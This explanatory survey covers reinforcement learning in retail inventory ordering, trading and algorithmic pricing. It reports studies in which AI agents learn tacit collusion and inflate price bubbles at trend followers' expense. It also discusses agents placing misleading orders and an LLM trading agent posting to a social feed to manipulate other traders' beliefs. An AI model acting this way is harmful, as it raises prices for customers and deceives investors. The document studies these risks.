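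The developers of one method ran this comparison, and Amazon's engineers might have gotten better results from their own method. Outsiders can at least repeat the simulated part, because *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) released open code for the simulator method and reproducible baselines. *DeepStock* built its version on that code.

At Amazon, Madeka and colleagues had the network output orders rather than a stock target because base-stock rules are not optimal with lost sales and random lead times. Maggiar and colleagues, also at Amazon, warn that a structure tailored to one model of the business could become obsolete after a small change. They prefer to penalize the agent during training whenever it breaks a known principle, for example by ordering more because it has more stock. In their tests with stable demand, the penalties barely changed average profit.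 The objection to a fixed structure applies less to *DeepStock*, whose network can raise or lower the target according to the stock on hand and in transit.

### JD.com and the problem of promotions

The Chinese online retailer JD.com tested another combination of old and new methods in September 2025. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) used an optimization model to calculate, in hindsight, good orders for past situations. They trained a small neural network to imitate those orders, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning. The reward gave equal weight to matching the optimization model's orders and to results in a simulator.

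The 30-day trial tested the agent on 331 snack products. Compared with similar products under JD.com's existing algorithm, their turnover time was 5.27 days shorter, their holding costs were 30 percent lower and their in-stock rate was 2.29 percentage points higher. Managers had chosen the products, favoring those whose automatic orders staff rarely changed. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the differences between the two groups in September 2024, when both used the existing algorithm. This reduced the improvement in turnover time to 4.07 days and the improvement in the in-stock rate to 0.47 points, so most of the difference in the in-stock rate predated the trial.

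Even the adjusted turnover gain is more than twice the 1.73 days that JD.com found in a simulation of 5,319 snack products. Live gains are usually smaller than simulated ones, so this result suggests that the 331 products were not typical or that the single month was unusually favorable.

The agent was less successful in Zhao and colleagues' simulation of a major promotion, where it cut total costs by 9.9 percent relative to the existing algorithm. The network had achieved 10 percent before reinforcement learning. The agent had learned mostly from ordinary days, when large stocks are wasteful, and in the example the paper examines it failed to build up stock before demand surged. Further training on a small set of expert decisions raised the saving to 11.2 percent. The average loss from holding too little stock was small here, but training any agent on average results gives it little incentive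 to prepare for rare events. Alibaba's comparison of July and August does not test this weakness, because those months had no major promotions.

### Late deliveries and simulator errors

Random lead times pose a similar risk. *DeepStock* trains its agent as if every delivery arrived on schedule, and acknowledges that the policy may hold too little stock if real delays vary widely. In the coffee shop example, the target of 120 leaves 15 units to spare, or about two days of sales, so a delivery five days late could empty the shelf for three days. Alibaba reports no such failure in practice and argues that the simpler model is worth the loss of realism because it trains better. Amazon's simulator does include random lead times, but the 2022 version assumed that suppliers always delivered the full quantity, so a policy that looked efficient in the simulator could run short when suppliers sent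 less.

Amazon later checked its simulator against a year-long randomized trial in which a reinforcement learning agent ordered about 20,000 products (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*). Simulated sales were close to real sales, but real orders were only about 70% of what the simulator predicted. One plausible reason is that Amazon's operating limits, which the simulator left out, changed some orders before they reached suppliers.

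This kind of simulation assumes that orders do not affect demand or lead times, and the trial also tested that assumption. Demand and lead times differed slightly between the products the agent managed and the others, so the assumption holds only approximately. An agent that changes how quickly suppliers deliver will face conditions that a replay of old records does not include.

Errors of this kind matter for Alibaba's rollout because the company compared real stock under the new agent with simulated stock under the old policies. In Amazon's check, real stock was about 90 percent of the simulated level when the simulator was reset to real figures each week, and about 104 percent when it ran without correction. Alibaba uses a different simulator, but errors of that size could produce most of an apparent 7 percent reduction in stock or hide a real one.

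## Trading agents, and collusion and manipulation in simulated markets

A trader can't test an agent on last year's prices the way a retailer can test an ordering policy on last year's demand, because a large order moves the price. Most evidence about trading agents therefore comes from simulated markets. In some of these, agents that trade for their own profit have learned to hold back from competing, and agents that plan ahead have learned to inflate prices at the expense of investors who follow trends.

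### Executing orders and quoting prices

*Execution* means buying or selling a large quantity at a good price. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares within an hour, at a starting price of $50. If it sells everything at once, it uses up the best offers and has to accept lower ones. If it sells slowly, the price may fall for unrelated reasons before it finishes. The agent's state includes the time left, the shares left and the current offers. Its action is the number of shares to sell now, or the lowest price to accept. Its reward is the money it receives, measured against the starting price. If the shares sell for an average of $49.96, the shortfall is four cents a share, or $4,000.

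*Market making* means continuously offering to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap is the *spread*. The agent's state includes its own stock of shares, recent price swings and competitors' quotes. Its action is the pair of prices, and its reward is the trading profit, usually minus a penalty for holding a large stock. An agent that buys 1,000 shares at $49.98 and sells them at $50.02 earns $40. If the price drops and it has to sell at $49.90, it loses $80. A wider spread earns more on each trade but attracts fewer trades, unless competitors widen their spreads too.

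Outsiders know little about which agents trade with real money. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. An order type is a set of instructions that an exchange offers its customers, so this system handles other people's trades and does not speculate for itself. The paper also reports that hedge funds often train execution agents in simulated markets before using them live, but it names no fund and gives no results. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), written for a European Central Bank forum, notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

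### Why a backtest misleads

The recorded prices in a backtest do not react to the agent's orders. Suppose the pension fund sells its shares in ten batches of 10,000, and each batch lowers the price of all later ones by a cent. If the recorded price stayed at $50, a simple backtest would credit the agent with $5 million. In the real market, the price would fall from $50.00 for the first batch to $49.91 for the last, and the fund would receive $4,500 less in total. A better backtest limits each sale to the buy orders on record at that moment. But the next record still shows the market as it was without the sale, so buy orders that the agent has already filled can reappear.

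This error does more damage to a learning agent than to a fixed rule. The agent searches for whatever scores well, including actions whose cost is missing from the records. It may learn to trade too much and too fast because it never pays for moving the price. For a market maker, the backtest also relies on assumptions about which quotes would have attracted a trade and how competitors would have responded to them.

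In a simulated market, prices can respond to an agent's trades. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, put reinforcement learning investors in a market with realistic patterns in returns, where the investors' trades moved prices. They compared the agents with an ideal investor who knew exactly how the market worked. The agents' behavior was qualitatively similar to the ideal investor's, but smaller in magnitude in some conditions. The weakness of this approach is that the researchers must choose how prices respond, and an agent's profit depends on that choice.

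### A market with two informed agents

Dou and colleagues built a simulated market to test whether trading agents would learn to collude. In each period, traders buy and sell a different short-lived asset, such as an option that is about to expire. Two agents know what the asset will pay. *Noise traders* place random orders. *Information-insensitive investors* ignore news about the asset and buy when its price is below its long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the total orders from the agents and the noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

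Suppose the asset will pay $1.20 more than average, and each unit that the agents buy raises the price by one cent from its average. Leaving out the noise, each agent's profit is

own order × ($1.20 − $0.01 × both agents' orders)

If each agent maximizes its own profit given the other's order, each buys 40 units. The price rises by 80 cents, and each agent earns 40 × $0.40 = $16. In a cartel, each would buy only 30 units, the price would rise by 60 cents, and each would earn $18. But an agent that bought 45 units while the other kept to 30 would earn $20.25, and the other's profit would fall to $13.50.

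Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where profits fall on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the cartel level. In the example, competitors earn $16 and a cartel earns $18, so a profit of $17.50 gives an index of 0.75. The cartel earns only 12.5 percent more than competitors do, so even this high index means profits about 9 percent above the competitive level.

The researchers then let Q-learning agents trade. Each agent's state was the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, and it could choose among 15 order sizes, which gives a table of 46,500 cells. The agents could not communicate, and each received only its own profit as a reward. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market and stopped a session only when neither agent's policy had changed for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

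In a market with very little noise, the index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. As the researchers added noise, the index first fell and then rose. The agents held back for different reasons when noise was low and when it was high.

### Restraint backed by a price trigger

When there is little noise, an agent can detect a competitor's large order from the price. In the example, a price rise of 60 cents means both agents held back, and a rise of 75 cents means one of them did not.

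The agents learn restraint indirectly. At first they choose orders at random, and large orders look profitable. As the random trials become rarer, both agents place large orders, prices move strongly and profits fall. Over many periods, the estimated value of a large order drops in every state. In occasional random trials, the agents then find that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. When both place small orders, the next price move is also moderate, which returns them to the same state. Profits are now higher, so the estimates for small orders keep rising.

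After a strong price move, however, large orders still have the highest estimated values, so the agents trade with restraint after moderate moves and aggressively after strong ones. This works as a punishment, although neither agent has a model of the other. An agent that places a large order gains at once, but the strong price move sets off a period of aggressive trading that costs both agents money.

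Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding unexpected orders to the noise after training. An extra order equal to 0.25 percent of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led the agents to trade aggressively in the next period, to about the same degree, and a weaker reaction followed one period later. The similar size of the responses fits a trigger, since a gradual response would have grown with the shock.

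The most convincing test removed the last price from the agents' state. Without that price, the agents could no longer detect a large order, and the index fell to zero.

Price triggers work only when prices reveal what the agents did. Large random orders hide the difference between a price rise of 60 cents and one of 75. Price triggers also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors, even if random orders are small. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so the agents have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and their orders barely affect the price. Price triggers also supported less collusion when the agents gave less weight to future profits, and when the researchers increased the number of agents beyond four.

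### Good strategies discarded after bad luck

In noisy markets, the agents showed no sign of punishing each other but still earned more than the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues attribute the extra profit to a bias in how the agents learn.

In the example, if one agent holds its order at 30 units, the other earns $18 on average by also buying 30, or $20.25 by buying 45. Suppose noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 60 units, which moves the price by another 60 cents. When they buy, the order of 45 loses $6.75 and the order of 30 breaks even. When they sell, the order of 45 earns $47.25 and the order of 30 earns $36. The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more.

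After a run of bad luck, the agent underestimates the profit from the larger order and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. A run of good luck makes the estimate too high, but the agent keeps placing the order and later results correct the error. Over time, the agent therefore discards aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. Because both agents have this bias, they trade less than competitors would, and each profits from the other trading less.

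The researchers checked this by forcing one agent to place a larger order for one period. That agent earned more, and the other lost money. In the next period the first agent went back to its old order, and the second did not react. The agents were therefore passing up profit, which the price trigger prevents them from doing in a quiet market.

This bias was the only source of collusion when noise was high or when there were few information-insensitive investors. It may affect other kinds of trading agents too. In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang points to work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market makers using Q-learning did not undercut each other's prices.

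A firm could reduce the bias with a lower learning rate, which averages luck over more periods. The March 2025 version of the study by Dou and colleagues lets the agents choose their own learning rates. They could settle on higher rates even though either one could have gained by lowering its own. The explanation is that if one agent improved its algorithm, the other would be pushed to improve too, until little profit remained for either. This explanation is less persuasive for real funds, where engineers choose the settings and can't see what their competitors have chosen.

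### Effects on the market and on other investors

Prices are less accurate when traders hold back. In the example, the asset is worth $1.20 more than average. Competing traders raise the price by 80 cents, leaving it 40 cents too low, while a cartel raises it by 60 cents, leaving it 60 cents too low. In the simulations, more collusion went with larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, whichever mechanism produced the collusion. Lower liquidity here means that a random order had a larger effect on the market maker's inventory.

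The agents' profits came from different sources in different markets. The table gives average profits and losses per period, in the model's own units. Market makers roughly broke even throughout.

| Information-insensitive investors | Noise (standard deviation of random orders) | Each agent | Information-insensitive investors' result | Noise traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
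| Many | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | 2 | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because the agents know what the asset is worth and the others don't. In the first row, each agent's profit is 10 percent above the competitive level, so each would have earned about 49 under competition. Collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108 that investors lost.

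In Wharton's interview with two of the researchers, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says noise traders become the main source of collusive profits when the market is very noisy. The table supports this only when noise is extreme or the market has few information-insensitive investors. At a noise level of 100, noise traders supplied less than a fifth of the agents' profits.

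### Objections to the collusion result

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the study rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues use a behavioral definition, under which traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could make a short-term gain, at the others' expense, by breaking the pattern.

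Brown's point matters for deciding whether anyone has done wrong, but it does not change the measured effect on prices. It applies more strongly to the learning bias than to the price trigger, because agents that answer a large order with aggressive trading at least behave like members of a cartel. With the learning bias, agents wrongly discard a good strategy, and their mistake happens to help their competitor. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias may not count as collusion in the sense that Calvano and colleagues use for pricing agents.

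Yang questions whether traders train their agents for this long in practice. At one period a second, around the clock, the shortest sessions would take almost eight months and the longest about 1,600 years. Yang adds that real market conditions vary, while the simulated market stayed the same throughout, and that real markets may not supply enough data. Dou and colleagues reply in part that firms already train trading agents in simulators because live training is slow and expensive.

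That answers the point about time, but the two agents in the experiment learned against each other from start to finish. Two real funds would train their agents separately, each against its own simulated competitors, and those agents might not hold back when they met.

Goldstein argues that results like these carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an agent does not know whether it is in a laboratory. People may behave differently when researchers are watching, but an agent's policy also depends on the market in which it learned. The simulated market had two informed traders, fixed conditions and a new asset every period. The study therefore shows that collusion can arise without instructions, but does not give a good estimate of how often it would arise among real funds.

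Yang also asks whether the agents have learned the economic principles behind a price trigger. Dou and colleagues don't claim they have, and describe the process as pattern recognition. The test that removed the last price shows that the agents' restraint depended on having that price, whether or not they understood the principles.

### Agents that plan

The agents in this experiment learned only from the results of past actions. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up study with Q-learning agents that also plan, by anticipating how their present trades will affect later conditions. The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling, and traders who try to correct wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

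Suppose good news raises an asset's true value by $10. The agents buy together until the price has risen by $15, and trend followers buy because the price is rising. The agents then sell, and the price falls to $10 above where it started. The agents profit from this bubble at the trend followers' expense. The same scheme can work in reverse after bad news.

Colluding through a bubble is harder to coordinate than simple restraint. Once the bubble is large, each agent wants to sell before the others do. And if an agent sells so early that no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. In the simulations, the agents solved both problems without communicating, by using more complex price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on trading patterns that made prices much less stable.

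Goldstein considers this a greater concern for regulators than the earlier result, because it affects the market's stability as well as its competitiveness. The evidence is again a simulation, and the scheme needs trend followers who keep buying into each rise. If these traders lost money repeatedly and changed their behavior, the scheme would be less profitable.

### Misleading orders and messages

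A single agent could also learn to mislead other traders. Many traders treat the orders waiting in the market as a sign of demand, so orders that give a false impression can move the price. An agent trained only on profit will repeat whatever was profitable, whether its orders were honest or misleading. In the United States, it is illegal to place orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, but it is difficult to judge the intent of an agent that acts on a table of estimates.

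A backtest would not reveal this behavior, because the traders in historical records can't react to misleading orders. A simulator can reveal it only if its traders draw conclusions from the orders they see.

Messages also give trading agents an opportunity to manipulate a market. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a trading agent controlled a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders in the simulation. Such an agent can profit by changing what other traders believe, so a firm that reviews only the agent's trades would miss the effect of its posts.

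### Market makers that compete

Agents that learn in the same market do not always collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) simulated market makers with different aims. In a zero-sum contest, one agent captured orders aggressively and average spreads narrowed, which made trading cheaper for customers. Another agent, placed among competitors that sought their own profit, won a dominant market share by adapting its quotes, and it reduced its competitors' profits less than the aggressive agent did.

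The zero-sum result is weak evidence about collusion, because the agents have no joint profit to protect. The second agent is a better counterexample, although a dominant market maker could itself become a problem. By contrast, *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reviews simulation studies in which competing market makers learned to keep spreads above the competitive level. The agents' rewards and opponents seem to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

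### The response of regulators

Financial regulators raised concerns about collusion between trading algorithms before there was clear evidence of it in real markets. According to the March 2025 version of the study by Dou and colleagues, the SEC had warned that these algorithms might learn to collude. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, had also said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. But Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023), an article on an early version of the research, said there was no evidence of such collusion in financial markets at the time.

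In 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, published a report on AI. *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), the advisers' article in Naked Capitalism, explains that the report examines how AI could interact with existing sources of systemic risk and what this implies for financial regulation. The report advises regulators and does not set rules for trading agents.

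Researchers disagree about how much the rules need to change. Goldstein argues that regulators who look for communication or intent will miss collusion among algorithms and may need a new approach. Yang concludes from the same experiments that policies based on economic theory should remain largely valid, because the agents behaved much as that theory predicts.

Dou and colleagues warn that restricting an agent's memory or complexity may prevent price triggers but strengthen the learning bias. A regulatory ban on using past prices could stop agents from punishing each other in a quiet market, but they could still trade cautiously in a noisy one.

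## How independent pricing agents arrive at high prices

The simulated traders raised their profits by trading less than they would under competition. Sellers can do the same by charging more. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two pricing agents can arrive at these higher prices without being told to cooperate or being able to communicate. Much of the later research, including work that disputes their interpretation, uses their simulated market.

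### The simulated market

Two shops sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. They set their prices at the same moment in every period, and each customer buys from one shop or buys nothing. The share of customers who buy from a given shop is

share = e^((a − own price)/μ) / [e^((a − own price)/μ) + e^((a − rival's price)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here a, the quality of each product, is 2. The parameter μ is 0.25 and reflects how different the products seem to customers. With a smaller μ, a small price cut would attract more of the rival's customers. The last term represents the option of buying nothing. Its quality a₀ is zero, so the term equals 1.

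Suppose both shops charge the competitive price of 1.473, at which neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Each product's term is e^(0.527/0.25) = 8.23, so each shop sells to 8.23 / (8.23 + 8.23 + 1) = 47.1 percent of customers. With a margin of 0.473 per sale, it earns about 0.223 per customer in the market. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, which gives them the highest joint profit, each sells to only 36.5 percent of customers but earns about 0.337 per customer in the market.

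The monopoly price is hard to maintain because each shop can earn more by undercutting it. If one shop drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the first sells to 62 percent of customers and earns 0.412. The other shop's profit falls to 0.200.

### From random prices to high ones

Each shop has its own Q-learning agent, which chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, and its reward is its own profit. It starts without the demand formula. The discount factor is 0.95 per period.

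At first both agents choose prices at random, and they do so less often as time passes. In the main experiment, an agent picks a random price 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that agents can't learn to collude while their rivals price at random. A rival that prices at random doesn't respond to anything the agent does, so the agent does best with a fairly low price, about 1.58 in this market.

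As random prices become rarer, each agent's price depends more on what both agents charged in the previous period. An agent can then learn that high prices in one period tend to lead to high prices in the next. Profits begin to rise long before the policies stop changing.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the agents captured 85 percent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, a measure called the *profit gain*. Both prices were constant in 64 percent of sessions, including the 28 percent in which the two agents charged the same price. The other 36 percent ended in repeating cycles, mostly between two pairs of prices. The average profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule.

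### Why price and profit measures differ

In a replication with 1,024 pairs of agents, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found an average price of 1.775. The paper confirms the high prices but disputes that the agents' responses to price cuts are what sustain them. The collusion index is

(1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.67

If both shops charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322, which is roughly 86 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. An index of 0.67 and a profit gain of 85 percent therefore correspond to almost the same outcome.

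The two measures differ because the first price increases bring most of the extra profit. A price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels gives 71 percent of the possible gain. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds little because the higher margin barely makes up for the lost sales.

The price measure is closer to what customers experience. At a price of 1.775, they pay about a fifth more than the competitive price, and the share who buy from either shop falls from 94 to 83 percent.

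### Market conditions that change the result

Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with one change at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms, 15 prices | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Large random demand shocks that agents can't observe | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
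| 100 prices | 70% |

Adding firms makes both coordination and learning harder. Each agent's table of values grows from 3,375 cells with two firms to about 50,000 with three and 760,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stays the same. When the researchers gave three firms more time to explore, the profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 percent. Part of the drop in profit gain with more firms is therefore due to undertrained agents.

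The profit gain depends heavily on how patient the agents are, and it fell to 16 percent with a discount factor of 0.35. A gain of up to 12 percent could come from the price grid alone, since the exact competitive price is not on it. Agents with no memory of past prices also ended close to competition. Neither kind of agent has a good reason to keep its price high, because an agent without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and a very impatient one gives little weight to how rivals would respond to its own.

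The discount factor is harder to interpret in calendar time. If a period is a day, a factor of 0.95 makes a dollar of profit a year from now worth less than a millionth of a cent today. A real firm values future profit far more than that, but Q-learning works poorly when the factor is very close to 1. Frick avoids the problem by having the agents maximize average profit per period, with no discounting.

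The timing of price changes also matters. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated firms that take turns setting prices. With few prices to choose from, the agents settled on collusive outcomes. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the other followed. Average prices in these cycles stayed above the competitive level.

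In a master's thesis, Ballestero added random costs to a market where agents take turns setting prices. Greater uncertainty made collusive outcomes harder to reach, and price wars eventually became the only pattern. A rival's low price may reflect a low cost, so the agent can infer less from it about what the rival will do next. Profits still exceeded the competitive level.

Agents can sometimes see a change in demand before they set prices, as hotels can when a festival is coming. Economic theory predicts that high prices are hardest to sustain during a visible boom, because a price cut then wins the most customers. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) notes that the pricing systems of airlines, hotels and online platforms adjust to changing market conditions. However, the agents that Calvano and colleagues tested could not see demand shocks in advance, so their 70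 percent profit gain does not show whether high prices would survive a visible boom.

### Limited stock and a deadline

Airlines and hotels also have a fixed number of seats or rooms, which they must sell by a certain date. In theory, this deadline should prevent collusion. In the last period, no agent has a reason to avoid undercutting its rival, because the rival can't respond later. If both agents expect competition in the last period, the same reasoning applies to the period before it, and so on back to the start.

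*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) tested this with two simulated airlines that sold tickets over 20 periods. The demand formula was the same, with 1,000 potential customers per period. Without a stock limit, each airline would sell about 471 tickets per period at the competitive price of 1.473. But each had enough seats for only 440 per period on average, which raised the competitive price to 1.693. The monopoly price stayed at 1.925.

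The researchers used two deep reinforcement learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network and trains it on randomly selected past records. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each adjustment. On a profit-based index from 0 to 1, PPO agents reached 0.43 and DQN agents 0.23. The DQN agents raised prices together early in the selling period and cut them near the end. Apparently they had learned that late price cuts go unpunished but had not extended that reasoning all the way back to the first period.

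The agents colluded more when the selling period was longer and less when the stock was smaller. A smaller stock also raises the competitive price, so customers can pay more for tickets even when the collusion index is lower.

### Deep methods give conflicting results

In several simulations, deep methods set prices much closer to the competitive level than tabular Q-learning did. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared three methods in the market described above and in two markets with identical products. The table shows approximate profit gains, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

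| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products, as in Calvano and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that DQN competes more because it trains on a random mix of past records, which breaks the link between one period and the next. Friedrich and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in their airline market, where DQN agents colluded more when they drew on a larger store of past records.

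Results for PPO vary even more. In a footnote, Frick reports that PPO agents reached profit gains above 80 percent in the market where Deng and colleagues found almost none. Frick's PPO agents charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have profited by undercutting them. The two studies set up their agents differently, and training details can decide the outcome. For example, Friedrich and colleagues made PPO agents compete by training them on experience from several copies of the market at once.

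Frick's main experiment used soft actor-critic, a method that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose prices, while keeping some randomness in the choice. Over 100 runs, profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent. According to Frick, purely random pricing would produce a gain of 40 percent, because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive level. The average is therefore weak evidence of coordination, although about one run in ten exceeded 50 percent.

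A firm or regulator can't predict prices just from knowing which algorithm sets them. Tabular Q-learning produces high prices most consistently, but it is the method least suited to a real shop with many products and changing demand.

### Finer price grids

Coordination may be easier on the 15-price grid than in practice, because real shops can change a price by a cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of prices but kept the price range and the training time of two million periods the same. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

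This looks inconsistent with the 70 percent profit gain that Calvano and colleagues found with 100 prices. The choice of measure explains part of the gap, because an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 percent if both firms charge the same price. The rest is probably because Calvano and colleagues trained the agents until their policies were stable, whereas the replication stopped training after a fixed time.

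With 200 prices, each agent's table has eight million cells. An agent updates one cell per period, so after two million periods it has tried at most a quarter of them. Nearly all the pairs ended at the same price, about 1.58, which is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. The agents may therefore have learned only how to respond to a random rival. The result shows that agents need much more experience to coordinate on a fine grid, but not that they would compete if they had enough experience.

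### Would a firm wait that long?

If a shop changed its price every hour, the 850,000 periods in the original experiment would take 97 years. The shop can't speed this up by changing prices more often, because it has to wait long enough to see how customers respond. Frick acknowledges that the gap between simulated and real market timescales may limit how far such results apply.

Exploration also costs the firms profit, though less than its long duration suggests. While both agents price at random, they earn more than the competitive profit, but either one could earn more by stopping. Against a rival that prices at random, an agent that always charges 1.58 earns about 0.31 per customer, while one that also prices at random earns about 0.28. The exploring firm gives up roughly a tenth of its profit, possibly for decades, and gets high prices in return only if its rival explores too.

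Pretraining in a simulator would avoid the wait, since a computer can run a session of the original experiment in seconds. But as with trading agents, the rival an agent meets in the market may differ from the one it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had trained with other partners, the profit gain first dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. The agents then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that was still tens of thousands of periods, which would take years at one price an hour.

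Faster algorithms could also shorten the learning time. Frick's soft actor-critic agents settled in about 50,000 periods, or almost six years of hourly prices, while the PPO agents needed only about 5,000, or seven months. In the airline market, PPO agents trained on 1,000 selling periods, which would take almost three years on a route with one flight a day. The DQN agents trained on 50,000, which would take 137 years. The fastest methods therefore learn within a firm's planning horizon, but their prices are also the most inconsistent.

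Faster learning can even prevent high prices. Frick discusses work by Asker and colleagues in which agents used a model of the market to estimate what every other price would have earned. These agents could calculate the profit from a lower price instead of having to discover it by chance. They learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning agents, and their prices usually ended at the competitive level.

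Even if firms accepted the learning time, both would have to choose suitable algorithms. Deng and colleagues gave two tabular agents different learning rates and found that the faster learner charged less and often earned more, especially when the rates were far apart. A firm could therefore gain by using different settings from its rival, whereas most of these experiments assume matching settings. According to Frick, *Artificial Collusion* similarly objects that a rational firm may not choose Q-learning if a rival can exploit the agent during training. Frick's experiments start after both firms have committed to learning algorithms, so they show that learning can be faster but don't test whether firms would choose those algorithms.

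## Whether learned high prices amount to collusion

Few researchers dispute that simulated pricing agents can end up with high prices. They disagree about why the prices stay high, and they use "collusion" to mean different things. A *supracompetitive price* is a price above the competitive level, whatever the cause. A *punishment scheme* is a strategy that keeps prices high by making price cuts unprofitable. For example, a shop that undercuts its rival gains briefly, then loses more when the rival responds with a low price. An *agreement* is an understanding between firms, such as the secret deal two merchants discuss in a tavern at the start of Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

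High prices, an agreement and a punishment scheme can each occur without the others. Two shops may charge too much because neither has tried a lower price, and two firms may agree on a high price and then fail to keep to it. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that a punishment scheme sustains. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) defends this usage because high prices can also result from poor learning. The agents in these experiments could not communicate, so the dispute is mainly about whether they learned to punish.

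### The case for a learned punishment scheme

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing agents punish a rival's price cut. Once two agents had settled on high prices, the researchers forced one to charge, for a single period, the price that earned the most against its rival's current price. Both agents then went back to their learned policies. The argument for collusion is that the rival responds by cutting its own price, both prices later recover, and the agent that cut first ends up with less profit than if it had not cut.

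*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a version of the 2020 study, reports what happened when one agent was forced to cut its price. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average.

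After the researchers forced a small price cut, both agents set prices below the forced price in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would happen in a punishment phase, but not if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. They also found that harsher responses were associated with higher profits across learning settings.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) supports this interpretation with a simpler market, where the learned strategies are easier to read. Its Q-learning agents also learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful ones used a strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift*. With two possible prices, an agent using this strategy charges the high price if both agents charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. If one agent cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high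 one.

### The same pattern without a working threat

The forced-cut test can also give a positive result when no such scheme keeps prices high. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel show this with two shops that can charge either a high (monopoly) price or a low (competitive) price. Each earns 0.337 per period if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

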